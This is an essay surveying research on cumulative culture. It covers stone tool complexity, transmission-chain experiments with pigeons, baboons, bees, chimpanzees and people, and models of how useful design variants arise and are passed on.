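The oldest evidence comes from stone tools. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, measured how complex the steps for making them were over that period. They compared the tools with a baseline for what people could make without cumulative culture, which is a way to estimate cumulative culture in the strong sense from objects alone. They found that the tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago and then became more complex.

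Popular Archaeology illustrates three stages. In the earliest, toolmakers struck sharp flakes off a stone, leaving an Oldowan core. Acheulean cleavers, from the second stage, are close to the baseline. The third includes the Levallois technique, in which the toolmaker shapes a core so that one well-placed blow will detach a flake of roughly the intended form. The early blows don't produce the wanted flake, so the toolmaker has to plan, or at least follow a sequence whose reward comes at the end.

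Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture probably began in the Middle Pleistocene (about 774,000 to 129,000 years ago). ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) lists other evidence from that period that fits this date, namely controlled fire, hearths and wooden structures that people built with hafted tools (stone blades attached to handles). Cumulative culture may be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans.

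The date depends on how much people could reinvent on their own, though. If they could reinvent more than Paige and Perreault assume, cumulative culture began later. It could also have begun earlier, in tools made from materials that rot. A community might have spent 100,000 years improving its wooden spears or carrying bags while its stone tools stayed simple, and archaeologists would probably never know.

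We can't tell from complexity alone how the improvements came about. Human brains were also growing during the Middle Pleistocene, so people may have become better at reasoning about stone, better at learning from one another, or both. A long sequence of steps could have come from one planner who pictured the finished flake, or from many toolmakers who each added a step that seemed to help.

Stone has one advantage over the other cases, because toolmakers left their broken pieces and spoiled cores where they worked. By fitting the flakes back onto a core, archaeologists can sometimes follow a failed attempt blow by blow. They can often see where the toolmaker went wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether he misunderstood the stone or simply missed.

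## Do animals accumulate culture with simpler minds?

Researchers can observe learning directly in living animals, for example by recording every flight a pigeon makes, but not in Stone Age toolmakers. If the behaviour of pigeons or bees improves from one generation of learners to the next, the improvement probably doesn't depend on human reasoning. An animal case can match human cumulative culture by showing repeated improvement, or by showing an animal learning something it could not have discovered alone.

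### Pigeons with new partners

A homing pigeon released repeatedly from the same place settles on its own route home and keeps to it, though the route is rarely the shortest. In *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, Sasaki and Biro (2017) tested whether new partners would improve such routes. They released pigeons at a farm 8.6 km from the birds' loft near Oxford. In each of ten chains, one pigeon flew home alone 12 times and then 12 times with a partner that had never visited the site. The researchers then replaced the first pigeon with another newcomer, and kept replacing the more experienced bird every 12 flights until the chain reached five generations, or 60 flights. For comparison, ten pigeons made 60 flights alone, and ten pairs made 60 flights without changing partners.

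All the pigeons improved over the first dozen flights, but the lone pigeons and the fixed pairs then stopped improving. In the chains, each newcomer made the route longer at first, but after 12 flights the new pair usually flew a shorter route than the previous generation had. The chains' routes were 1.2 km shorter at the end of the fifth generation than at the end of the first. Over the same period, the lone pigeons shortened theirs by only 0.05 km, and the fixed pairs lengthened theirs by 0.04 km. Only eight chains and six fixed pairs were left for the final comparison, because pigeons got lost or flew apart.

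People showed the opposite pattern in the item-combining experiment by Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, where those who worked alone for as long as a whole chain did best. This is probably because people keep looking for something better, while a pigeon mostly stops exploring once it knows a way home and so leaves more for the rest of its chain to improve.

Sasaki and Biro proposed that newcomers introduce changes, the pair learns the resulting route, and the pigeons notice and drop changes that made the trip worse. The last step would be selection, but two later studies suggest the pigeons may not need it.

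### Navigators with four rules

Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, simulated the experiment with agents that follow four rules:

- Goal direction: head roughly toward home.
- Social proximity: stay near the other agent and fly the same way.
- Route memory: head for the next landmark remembered from earlier trips.
- Continuity: avoid sharp turns.

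At every step, an agent draws one random direction around each of these four bearings and follows the weighted average of the four draws. The standard deviation is about 57 degrees for the direction of home and about 23 degrees for a well-remembered landmark. The agents can't compare trips or communicate on purpose.

Chains of these agents still improved. Dalmaijer measured a route's efficiency by dividing the straight-line distance by the distance travelled, so a straight route scores 1. With the weights that produced the largest gains, efficiency rose by 0.091 per generation in the chains but barely rose for lone agents and fixed pairs.

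He calls the cause "regression to the goal". Suppose the inherited route bulges west of the straight line home. The experienced agent steers for its next landmark, so its errors scatter around the old route. The newcomer has not learned these landmarks, so its errors scatter around the direction of home, which lies to the east. This makes it more likely to stray east of its partner than west. Because the two stay close together, the newcomer pulls the pair slightly toward the straight line, and then memorises this shorter path. Later it becomes the experienced partner, and the next newcomer shortens the path again.

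Dalmaijer then replaced each rule in turn with random noise. When social proximity or route memory was replaced, agents still got home by fairly direct routes, but those routes barely improved between generations. Without goal direction, no agent got home. Without continuity, routes were far longer but still improved between generations. In this model, a rough sense of direction, a tendency to stay together, and memory were enough to produce this improvement.

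None of these is causal understanding or judgement of results. But the sense of direction contributes a great deal to the improvement, because it biases every newcomer's mistakes toward the right answer. A bow maker has no comparable guide to a better bow.

The chains also seem to have been partly compensating for a drawback of route memory. With the weights that gave the best final routes, chains reached an efficiency of 0.884 and fixed pairs 0.875. Fixed pairs with no route memory reached 0.897. Gains between generations were largest when agents relied heavily on memory, which kept them on poor early routes until a newcomer led them away. Dalmaijer avoids calling the result culture because the agents only follow one another.

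### Averaging or choosing?

In *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026) used the real pigeons' flight records to build artificial chains from the routes that lone birds had settled on. They combined each pair of routes by one of seven rules. The simplest rule averages the two routes equally. Others give more weight to the experienced bird's route or to the shorter route. Favouring the shorter route requires pigeons to judge which one is shorter.

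All seven rules shortened the routes over the generations, but only equal averaging matched both the efficiency of the real chains and the influence of the experienced bird. Banerjee and colleagues estimated influence from which bird flew in front, and found that the two birds had about equal influence throughout. If pigeons had been choosing the shorter route, the experienced birds should have gained influence over time, because they carried the improved routes.

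Averaging helps because different pigeons err on different sides of the straight line, so their errors partly cancel. It also stops helping fairly soon. In the fifth generation, the newest bird's preference makes up half the route, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and the first two birds a sixteenth each. If the birds' errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is the sum of the squares of these shares:

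1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256 + 1/256 ≈ 0.34.

A flock of n birds that averaged their routes equally would have a variance of 1/n, so the chain does about as well as a flock of three. Even an endless chain could not reduce the variance below 1/3. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the real chains did somewhat worse, matching a flock of 2.12 birds by the fifth generation.

This analysis doesn't rule out selection, because it assumes that pigeons apply each rule perfectly. A pigeon that tried to pick the better route but often misjudged might look much like one that averaged. Still, the analysis shows that improvement over generations isn't enough to establish selection. It also makes the pigeons a poor model for how the bow developed, since the average of a long yew bow and a short sinew-backed one would probably shoot worse than either. Banerjee and colleagues likewise doubt that averaging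 could produce complex human inventions.

Pigeons may also remember routes better together. In *Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information*, Morford, Lewin and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of pigeons on a route and then kept them away from it for eight weeks. Afterwards, pairs flew closer to the old route than birds tested alone, probably because the partners had forgotten different parts of it. But pairs didn't get home more efficiently, and after extra training and a shorter break, they remembered the route no better than single birds. So a pair can make up for its members' poor memories without improving the route they learned.

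Wild bighorn sheep may offer a parallel. According to *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a population that had lived in its area for over 200 years migrated twice as efficiently as one established for at most 35 years. This looks like repeated improvement, but nobody recorded the intermediate generations.

### Baboons copying patterns

In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (2014), Claidière, Smith and colleagues ran transmission chains with 15 Guinea baboons that had free access to touch screens. A baboon saw a grid of 16 squares, four of them red. After 0.4 seconds the red squares turned white, and the baboon earned wheat if it touched at least three of those four. The first baboon in each chain saw 50 random patterns. The squares it touched, including its mistakes, formed the patterns shown to the next baboon. Six chains ran for 12 generations.

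In the first generation, the baboons reproduced 37% of the patterns without error, and by the twelfth they reproduced 72%. The inherited patterns had become easier. The baboons hadn't become better at the task, since their scores on new random patterns fell slightly over the same generations. More and more of the inherited patterns were four connected squares, as in Tetris, although these shapes make up only 6.2% of all possible patterns. Some chains also ended with clearly different mixtures of shapes.

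The baboons' high copying fidelity was therefore a result of the process, not a condition for it. An inaccurate copy survived if the next baboon found it easy to reproduce, so the patterns became easier for baboons to remember, though no baboon intended this. The mistakes reduced *a* in Henrich's formula, the amount by which learners typically fall short. The baboon result doesn't settle whether people need high copying fidelity.

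The patterns improved repeatedly, but only by becoming easier to copy, since connected squares earned no more wheat than any other pattern a baboon got right. It's also unclear whether the results were beyond what one baboon could produce alone. Claidière and colleagues started each baboon on random patterns and then gave it its own answers to copy for eleven more rounds. Connected shapes were less common than in the chains between baboons, but the odds differed by only about 30%. The baboons also couldn't watch one another answer. A computer stored each set of answers and showed it to the next baboon, so the experiment doesn't show that baboons could maintain such a tradition themselves.

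Saldana, Fagot and colleagues (2019), in *High-fidelity copying is not necessarily the key to cumulative cultural evolution*, went further and rewarded participants for not copying. Twelve baboons and 90 children aged five to seven saw four coloured squares and had to touch four other squares. Random touching would succeed 27% of the time. Each participant's answer became the pattern shown to the next, as before. The success rate rose over ten generations in both species.

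The baboons came to answer on the opposite side of the screen from the pattern they saw. The children did something similar but also tended to keep the shape, so a line at the top became a line at the bottom in one generation and returned to the top in the next. As a result, children two generations apart increasingly gave identical answers, even though the task was meant to prevent copying.

Saldana and colleagues conclude that cumulative culture doesn't depend on accurate copying. Their result supports this in the weak sense, but the baboons' accumulation is less gradual than it appears from the rising scores. The baboons' habit of switching sides appeared mostly in the first generation and then stayed at about the same level. They also didn't need to preserve anything difficult, only to inherit patterns that left a clear space on the other side. Something harder to preserve, such as a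 recipe for sinew glue, would be lost if it were copied this inaccurately.

### Learning what they could not discover

The pigeons and baboons improved things that one animal might have managed alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) tested a task that one animal could not. They built a box with sugar solution under a clear lid. To turn the lid, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which gave no reward, and then push a red tab.

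Three bee colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box. One pushed a blue tab all the way, but only once. The trainers couldn't teach bees to push the blue tab until they put a temporary reward under it. But when 15 untrained bees foraged alongside trained ones, five learned the whole sequence without ever being rewarded for the first step.

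How the trained bee opened the box seems to have mattered. All five bees that learned had partners that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement, while none of the five whose partners made two separate pushes learned. A bee that followed closely behind a squeezing partner ended up squeezing too, so it could repeat the movement without imitating what it saw. Bees seem to be very bad at discovering actions whose reward comes later, but some overcame this by following a partner.

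The bees therefore learned something they probably couldn't have found alone. Bumblebees forage for about eight days on average, so 24 days is a generous test, although a very rare bee might still have solved the box. But people designed the box and worked out how to train the first bees, and the learners didn't improve the method.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, found the same in chimpanzees. They taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups to operate a puzzle box. Fourteen others then learned it, although the groups had failed during the previous three months with all the necessary materials at hand. This too shows learning beyond what the animals had invented, without repeated improvement. Three months is a small part of a chimpanzee's life, so the test was less generous than the one for bees.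 In an earlier study, which *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes, five chimpanzees tested alone invented only part of a sequence, but some in a group without a demonstrator eventually found all of it.

Chimpanzees have done worse in other experiments. Dean and colleagues gave a puzzle box with several stages to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The more advanced solutions spread only among the children, who also taught, imitated and shared a great deal, according to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees failed to learn the skill even after full demonstrations. *The method of exclusion (still) cannot identify specific mechanisms of cultural inheritance* calls the evidence that apes copy forms they couldn't produce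 alone "highly debated". The later puzzle-box result weakens this doubt but doesn't remove it, because the chimpanzees may have learned which parts to handle without copying how the demonstrator moved.

Wild chimpanzees have the best claim to both properties at once. Some use several tools in sequence, called a tool set, to get one food. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared the behaviour of different populations with genetic signs of recent migration between them, and found that complex tool sets were linked to contact. Migrants bringing techniques that others built on would produce this pattern, as in Henrich's model for people. But the link is a correlation, and populations that exchange migrants may also have similar forests and food. Nobody has seen earlier versions of the tool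 sets or shown that a chimpanzee couldn't invent one alone.

### Cumulative but not open-ended?

The main objection to the animal cases is that performance improves toward one fixed best result and then stops. Sasaki and Biro accept this about their pigeons, whose routes became more efficient but not more complex and could never be shorter than a straight line. Bridges and colleagues add that a single pigeon could in theory have found the same route. The baboons' task also had a limit, because no baboon could do better than copy every pattern correctly.

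Derex distinguishes two types of cumulative culture. In Type I, people make better use of natural phenomena they already exploit, while in Type II they start using new ones. Adjusting the weights on a wheel is Type I, and adding sinew to a bow for the first time is closer to Type II. Derex argues that human culture is open-ended mainly because of Type II.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that other animals' culture also accumulates changes. In their view, human culture stands out because it is open-ended, meaning that it can keep expanding into new possibilities.

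The pigeons and baboons fit this proposal if "cumulative" is meant in the weak sense, although the pigeons fit less well if they only average their routes. *The transition from animal to human culture* is more sceptical, holding that animal traditions spread and persist but generally don't improve. Human culture may still be the only kind that is cumulative in the strong sense. The pigeons and baboons improved repeatedly but didn't clearly exceed what an individual could do. The bees and the captive chimpanzees did more than they had managed alone, but they didn't improve anything. No experiment has shown both results in the same animals. The chimpanzee tool sets might be an example of both, but the evidence is indirect.

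Culture can also go beyond what an individual could achieve without being open-ended. A community trying to open a lock with a billion combinations could succeed after many generations by handing down a list of failed attempts. No member could do this alone, but once the lock was open, the task would be finished. The community's culture would be cumulative in the strong sense but not open-ended. Showing that an animal can learn what it can't invent would therefore not be enough to refute Morgan and Feldman.

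The researchers chose tasks with a fixed end, so these experiments also don't show that animals can only improve toward one. The task in which people improved a wheel had a fixed end too, the wheel's top speed, but that isn't evidence that human culture has a limit.

Animal traditions may stay simple for reasons other than simple minds. A bumblebee colony in a temperate climate usually lasts one season, and the young queens that survive it have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers. Whatever the colony discovered would be lost each year even if bees were much cleverer. Claidière and colleagues suggest that some traditions also leave little room for change. A stick for catching termites must fit into a termite nest, while their baboons could change the patterns in almost any way. A better test would use a task in which solving one problem provides the materials for the next,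 as in the totem-pole experiment with people, and in which the animals rather than a computer had to preserve each solution.

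## Must useful new variants come from reasoning?

The best argument that cumulative culture needs capable individuals starts from the fact that copying can spread an invention, such as the sinew-backed bow, only after somebody has made it. If most changes to a complex design make it worse, people who change it at random will rarely produce anything worth copying.

How much weight the argument carries depends on how rare good designs are and how people look for them.

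### Searching at random

The experimental wheel has four weights with 12 settings each, so it has 20,736 possible versions. A design with ten such parts has 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion.

Each chain in the 2019 wheel experiment had 25 trials. If people tried 25 designs at random and kept the best, it would on average be at about the 96th percentile of all possible designs. This is because the best of n random draws is on average n/(n + 1) of the way from worst to best, which is 25/26 for 25 draws. The result is the same whether there are 20,736 possible designs or 62 billion.

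So the number of designs matters less than the share of them that are good enough. If one in ten is good enough, 25 random draws will include at least one good design 93% of the time. If only one in a million is, the chance is 0.0025%, and people would need about 693,000 draws for an even chance. A design at the 96th percentile is then useless, since a kayak better than 96% of random arrangements of skin and bone, for example, will still sink.

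Extra parts usually make good designs rarer, because each part is one more thing that can be wrong. Suppose each part has 12 possible settings, 3 of which are acceptable, and a design works only if every part has an acceptable setting. Then one in 256 four-part designs works, but only about one in a million ten-part designs does.

### Smooth and rugged problems

In practice, people start from a bow that works and change it a little, rather than drawing designs at random. This works very well on a smooth problem, where similar designs perform similarly and small improvements lead all the way to the best design. If each of the ten parts has a best setting regardless of the others, a maker can try the 11 other settings of the first part, keep the best one, then move to the next part. That takes 110 trials instead of 62 billion, and the maker doesn't need to know why a setting is good.

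On a rugged problem the parts depend on one another, so a change that improves one design can ruin another. In the most extreme case, changing one part gives a design whose quality is unrelated to the old one's. Each ten-part design has 110 neighbours that differ from it in one part, and it is better than all of them with probability 1/111. About 560 million designs are therefore dead ends, where changing any one part makes the design worse. A maker who accepts only improvements will stop at one of them. On average a dead end is better than about 99% of all designs, but a design of that quality still fails if only one in a million works.

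Real tools are somewhere in between. Suppose a stronger bow shoots worse with the old arrows and stiffer arrows fly worse from the old bow, but the two together are an improvement. Somebody then has to change both at once. The table is for a ten-part design that exactly one combination of changes would improve, and for makers who try combinations at random.

| Parts that must change together | Possible changes | Attempts for an even chance | Time if 100 makers each try one a year |
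|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 76 | under a year |
| 2 | 5,445 | 3,774 | 38 years |
| 3 | 159,720 | about 111,000 | 1,100 years |
| 4 | 3,074,610 | about 2.1 million | 21,000 years |

If the makers know that the strength of the bow has to match the stiffness of the arrows, but not why or which settings go together, they have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations to try. They reach an even chance of success after 84 attempts. Knowing which two parts have to match helps them as much as having 45 times as many makers. This is guided variation, and it requires far less than a full understanding of the bow.

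The table makes blind search look somewhat worse than it is. In practice, several combinations might help, and a man who has run out of good arrows might use a poor match for a while and find a better one by chance. Miu and Morgan's simulated copiers also handled interacting steps by recombining options from successful agents, although those options came from the first generation's reasoning.

### Technical reasoning

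In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) argue that reasoning about physical objects guides people toward useful new variants. Boyd and colleagues had written that nobody is smart enough to acquire all the information needed to survive in any one habitat. Osiurak and Reynaud agree, but add that everybody is smart enough to acquire each piece of it and to come up with new pieces. On this view, no one person could have invented the bow, because it contains too many ideas for one lifetime, but somebody could have worked out each idea.

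Their main example of technical reasoning is cutting a tomato. A cook starts from the rough principle that something hard and sharp will cut something softer. She looks for an object with those properties, imagines drawing it across the tomato, and then does it. If the knife slips, she changes the angle or picks another tool. She expects a saw to cut a board for the same reason. She learned the principle from experience and would find it hard to put into words.

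Osiurak and Reynaud think people use this one ability both to copy and to invent. Someone watching a spear being made uses it to work out which steps matter. Later she uses it to think of a better step, so her trial and error is "reasoned".

Some evidence comes from people with damage to the left side of the brain. Those who have trouble with familiar tools tend to have trouble with new ones too, which suggests that they have lost a general ability and not just some memorised movements. The damage typically includes area PF, a region of the left parietal lobe. Other evidence comes from chains of ten people who built paper aeroplanes or wire towers. Learners' scores on separate tests of technical reasoning were the best predictor of how well the chains did, whether the learners had watched their predecessors or talked to them.

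In a later study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025) scanned people's brains while they watched videos. Area PF was more active when someone made a tool, or taught how to make it, than when someone merely moved objects. But it wasn't more active when viewers saw only the tool at three stages and had to infer how it was made, which seems to require the most reasoning. One of the theory's main predictions therefore failed, though Bluet and colleagues suspect, perhaps rightly, that seeing each stage for a few seconds without handling the object was too unlike real reverse engineering.

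This is good evidence that people reason about tools while learning to make them, but weaker evidence that this reasoning improves the tools. People who reason well about objects may also be better at building things or at noticing what works.

Osiurak and Reynaud answer the 2019 wheel results by pointing out that technical reasoning can rest on false beliefs. At six months, for example, babies expect an object to stay up if it touches its support at all. Later they expect it to need more contact, and by about nine months they take into account how its weight is distributed. The early beliefs are wrong, but they still help babies predict what will fall. Students with a partial theory of the wheel could have been reasoning in the same way. Högberg and colleagues likewise saw their participants keep to a reasonable range of weight placements, though they suspect the weights' starting positions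 had partly suggested that range.

This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test. If false beliefs count as technical reasoning, low scores on a test of understanding can't be evidence against the theory. Running the wheel chains with random changes would be a better test.

### What crows can do

Osiurak and Reynaud also hold that only humans have technical reasoning and that cumulative technology could not have arisen without it. The philosophers Ross Pain and Rachael Brown rejected both claims in a 2021 paper, which is also a chapter of Pain (2022), *Evidence, Inference and Human Evolution*.

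Pain and Brown conclude that people differ from other tool users in degree. They think that other tool-using animals also have technical reasoning, but that people have far more knowledge to apply it to, thanks largely to social learning. Much of their evidence comes from New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools to pull grubs out of branches. In one experiment, crows that had learned to avoid a trap while getting food out of a tube immediately solved a similar problem on a table, although the two looked different. A crow that had simply learned to keep food away from holes might have done the same. In another experiment, crows judged how heavy unfamiliar objects were from how they moved in the wind. Some Australian birds of prey also use tools, carrying burning sticks to unburned ground to flush out animals.

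They also find it implausible that a complex new mental ability appeared in humans from nothing. And they argue that if another animal has cumulative culture, technical reasoning can't be both unique to humans and necessary for cumulative culture, because that animal either has technical reasoning or manages without it.

The complex tools of New Caledonian crows are a possible example, since they show "suggestive evidence of cumulative change" (Taylor and Jelbert 2020). But nobody has watched these tools improve, and the pigeons' shorter routes aren't tools. Osiurak and Reynaud could also avoid the dilemma by dropping the claim of uniqueness and keeping the claim of necessity. This would weaken their argument little, because good variants are just as rare for any species looking for them.

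### Reconstructing instead of copying

Useful variants can also arise when nobody is trying to improve anything. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, imagine a lecturer who misspells a word. A student taking notes writes it correctly, reconstructing it from what she saw and what she already knew.

If many learners change things in the same direction, their versions cluster around a particular form, called an attractor, such as the connected squares in the baboon experiment. This process is called cultural attraction. The name is a bit misleading. Dan Sperber, quoted in *What are cultural attractors?*, explains that an attractor is only a statistical pattern and "does not physically 'attract' anything".

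Attraction can produce a variant that nobody in the population had, which selection among copies can't do. Suppose 100 notebooks all contain the same misspelling. In each round, 100 new students each copy a random notebook, and a student who meets the mistake corrects it 80% of the time. After one round about 80 notebooks have the right spelling, and after two rounds about 96 do, even though no student preferred to copy a notebook with the right spelling. Guided variation is one kind of attraction, as when a fisherman imagines how a larger hook would hold the local fish and then makes one.

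But learners' minds may also lead them toward forms that are no better. People who learn the word for red settle on much the same typical red because they see colours in similar ways. The baboons got no extra wheat for producing connected squares. Attraction therefore more easily explains why designs are similar than why they work.

Selective copying can determine which idea spreads even when learners' minds reduce a whole range of ideas to a few attractors. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* describes a model by Henrich and Boyd in which people may think of the moon as a being with intentions or as a big rock. Mixtures of the two ideas are less coherent, so learners tend to turn them into one or the other. If those who think of the moon as a rock are more successful, or just more vocal, others copy them and that idea spreads.

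### When the best design is unintuitive

Attraction helps less if the best design isn't where people's intuitions lead. Thompson and Griffiths (2021) tested this in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*. They had 1,250 people, in chains of ten, use sliders to set the length and width of a virtual arrowhead. One design scored highest, and scores fell smoothly the further an arrowhead was from it.

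Thompson and Griffiths first measured people's bias. In 25 chains, each person saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds and redrew it from memory, without testing it. The researchers averaged these 250 drawings to estimate what people took to be a typical arrowhead. The other 1,000 people also redrew an arrowhead from memory, but then had four practice shots with similar designs before making a final one for a bonus. The researchers divided them among four environments that differed only in which arrowhead was best.

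People scored an average of 950 out of 1,000 when the best arrowhead was closest to the typical one and 856 when it was furthest away. Scores levelled off after the third generation. On average, people's arrowheads were only about a third of the way from the typical design to the best one.

Thompson and Griffiths' model explains why the chains stopped short. Suppose memory moves a design θ toward the typical design μ by a fraction λ of the distance between them, and practice moves it toward the best design θ* by a fraction s. The chain settles where the two movements cancel out:

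s(θ* − θ) = λ(θ − μ), which gives θ = μ + (θ* − μ) × s/(s + λ).

If s/(s + λ) is one third, then λ is twice s, so for a given distance, memory moved the design twice as far as practice did. Further generations don't help, because each generation loses as much as it gains.

They also simulated learners without any bias, who tried four random designs close to the inherited one and passed on the best. Those chains reached the best arrowhead in every environment, so blind small steps did better than people. But the simulated learners inherited the design exactly, while people had to redraw it from memory. Someone holding her predecessor's arrowhead would probably lose much less. The experiment is therefore better evidence that biased memory limits improvement than that biased ideas about what to try do. (The misleading theory in the 2025 wheel study is better evidence of the second.)

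Each person also inherited only one arrowhead, so nobody could copy the better of two. Thompson and Griffiths leave open whether having that choice would have overcome the bias. People's intuitions also had some value, since the arrowheads they drew purely from memory would have scored higher than random designs in three of the four environments.

### Knowing what things are for

Learners may also be guided by what they know about ordinary objects. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, studied this kind of knowledge, such as the fact that sharp stones cut and plant fibres bind, which people can know without knowing why it is true. The study used the task from Derex and Boyd's totem-pole experiment, in which players start with six items and combine up to three at a time to discover new ones. Ten items allow 285 combinations,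 and all 184 items would allow more than a million.

Yaman and colleagues first simulated populations of 100 agents, each making ten attempts per generation. Some agents had a small neural network that learned from successful recipes which items play similar roles. For example, if red paint worked with a log and blue paint had been useful in similar ways, an agent with the network was more likely to try blue paint with a log. Some agents could also copy recipes from the most successful agent.

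The network alone increased the number of items a population discovered about as much as copying alone did, but then progress stalled. Populations with both discovered about twice as many items as those with copying alone. Copied recipes gave the networks more examples to learn from, so the networks suggested better combinations.

In the experiment, 1,243 people played for about ten minutes, either alone or in groups of six who could look at one another's discoveries. Half saw pictures of real objects, and the rest saw abstract symbols that followed the same recipes. Groups with pictures discovered about 73% more different items than groups with symbols, which did no better than computer programs that combined items at random and copied one another.

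For individual players, knowledge and social learning had effects of similar size. Replacing the pictures with symbols reduced the number of items each player found by about a third, while working in a group raised it by about 43% among players who had pictures. The pictures increased a group's total more when its members looked at one another's work more often. But the average player gained no more from group work with pictures than with symbols, since anyone can copy a recipe made of symbols.

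This is strong evidence that people's knowledge leads them to better variants than chance would. Blind search still had some success, since the groups with symbols found more than half as many items, but I expect the gap to grow as the number of possible combinations increases. The task also favoured common sense, because its recipes reward combinations like fixing a stone to a stick. If the recipes had defied common sense, the pictures might have misled people, and Yaman and colleagues accept that people's knowledge can make them overlook counterintuitive discoveries.

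They also argue that general reasoning can't explain the advantage, because the people with symbols could still reason. But the symbols gave those people no physical properties, such as hardness, to apply technical reasoning to. Osiurak and Reynaud cite evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are separate. People with semantic dementia lose their knowledge of what tools are for, yet may still use tools fairly well. The experiment removed both kinds at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

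The simulated agents began with no knowledge and built it up from their own and others' successes, so useful guidance doesn't require exceptional individuals. Unlike people, though, each new agent had the advantage of inheriting its parent's whole network. The similarities the networks learned between items correlated at 0.65 with those in a language model trained on text, which suggests that such models could also be a source of good variants.

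### How much guidance is enough?

People need almost no guidance to solve a smooth problem like the arrowheads, as long as they can copy accurately and tell which result is better. They also need little guidance when a problem has many good solutions, because even random attempts will find one. Guidance matters when several parts have to change together and the population can't try enough combinations.

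For the ten-part design, 100 makers who each try one new variant a year make 10,000 attempts in a century. If only one variant is an improvement, they can expect to find it without guidance when it changes one or two parts. When it changes three parts, their guesses must be about 16 times better than chance, and when it changes four, about 300 times better. Knowing which three parts need to change together is more than enough, because it makes a guess 120 times more likely to succeed. Knowing which four need to change together makes a guess 210 times more likely to succeed, and knowing whether one of those parts should be larger or smaller roughly makes up the rest. Makers could get such hints from technical reasoning, but also from a similar tool or a neighbour.

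People also need more guidance when their circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without understanding it may do well until the usual materials run out, but will then often need to know why it worked to adapt it. For example, bow makers who moved to a coast without yew might have found that a spruce copy of their old bow snapped, even when they made it slightly longer or thinner. Knowing even a little, such as that sinew is hard to tear, could have helped them decide what to try next.

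## Which learning abilities are needed, and can culture supply them?

When someone improves a bow by lashing sinew to it, the improvement lasts only if other people learn to make bows that way. They have to copy the lashing accurately enough for it to work and prefer the new bow to the old kind. An apprentice may be good at copying but bad at judging which bow is better, or the reverse.

### Copying accuracy in a model

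If a community passes a skill on to each new generation with probability f and otherwise loses it for good, the skill lasts 1/(1 − f) generations on average. That is 5 generations if f is 80%, 10 if it is 90% and 100 if it is 99%. The longer a skill lasts, the more chances people have to improve it or combine it with another.

Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated this process in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. Their model tracked the techniques a population knew, rather than the people who knew them. Each population began with two of ten basic techniques. At every step, the population invented another basic technique, combined two it had, refined one, or lost one. A combination was as useful as the better of its parts, and a refined technique as useful as the original, plus or minus some random variation. The model represented copying accuracy only through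 the chance of losing a technique.

Over 5,000 steps, small changes in accuracy were enough to start cumulative culture. The rates of combination and refinement had less effect, and the rate of new inventions had almost none.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. The chances of the four events add up to one, so nearly every step either adds a technique or removes one. If the chance of a loss is 40%, the population gains one technique every five steps on average and ends with about 1,000. If it is 60%, the population keeps losing almost everything it invents. A small change in accuracy can therefore matter much more when the chance of a loss is near 50% than elsewhere. Lewis and Laland also found broadly similar results in simulations where the four rates varied independently.

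Every run of the model also includes selection, in that less useful techniques are more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland justify this on the grounds that people tend to copy those who are successful. Their result is therefore good evidence that accuracy matters among people who already copy selectively, but it doesn't show whether accuracy matters more than selection.

People can also pass on a skill accurately without copying movements precisely. In *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, Truskanov and Prat argue that precise copying works when conditions are constant but is vulnerable when they vary, and that combining copying with trial and error may be more robust. For example, a bowyer who repeats his uncle's exact cuts on driftwood with a different grain may make a worse copy of the bow than one who adjusts the cuts.

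### Baskets

Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, compared ways of learning by asking 190 people to build a basket that would carry as much dry rice as possible. Each builder had five minutes and 13 kinds of material, such as string, newspaper and drinking straws. Ten people worked alone and made six baskets each. The others formed 30 chains of six and learned in one of three ways:

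- In emulation chains, people examined earlier baskets and heard how much rice these had carried, but didn't see anyone build.
- In imitation chains, people watched earlier members build, but nobody told them how the baskets had performed.
- In teaching chains, people who had already tested their baskets advised the next builder without touching the materials.

| | Last basket beat the first | Later baskets that broke |
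|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 of 10 people | 15 of 50 |
| Emulation | 8 of 10 chains | 14 of 50 |
| Imitation | 8 of 10 chains | 10 of 50 |
| Teaching | 7 of 10 chains | 1 of 50 |

The amount of rice rose at a similar rate in all four groups. Emulators copied less accurately, changing more materials from one basket to the next, but their baskets still improved. People who knew how the previous basket had done changed more when it had done badly, which is sensible because a bad basket isn't worth copying accurately.

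The comparison mixes copying with judgement, however, because the emulators knew the scores and the imitators didn't. In an earlier experiment that Zwirner and Thornton describe, people built a weight-bearing device out of clay and reeds. The emulators didn't know how well earlier devices had worked, and only the imitators improved. Knowing the scores may therefore have made up for the basket emulators' inaccurate copying, but it can't have been essential to improvement, since the basket imitators improved without it.

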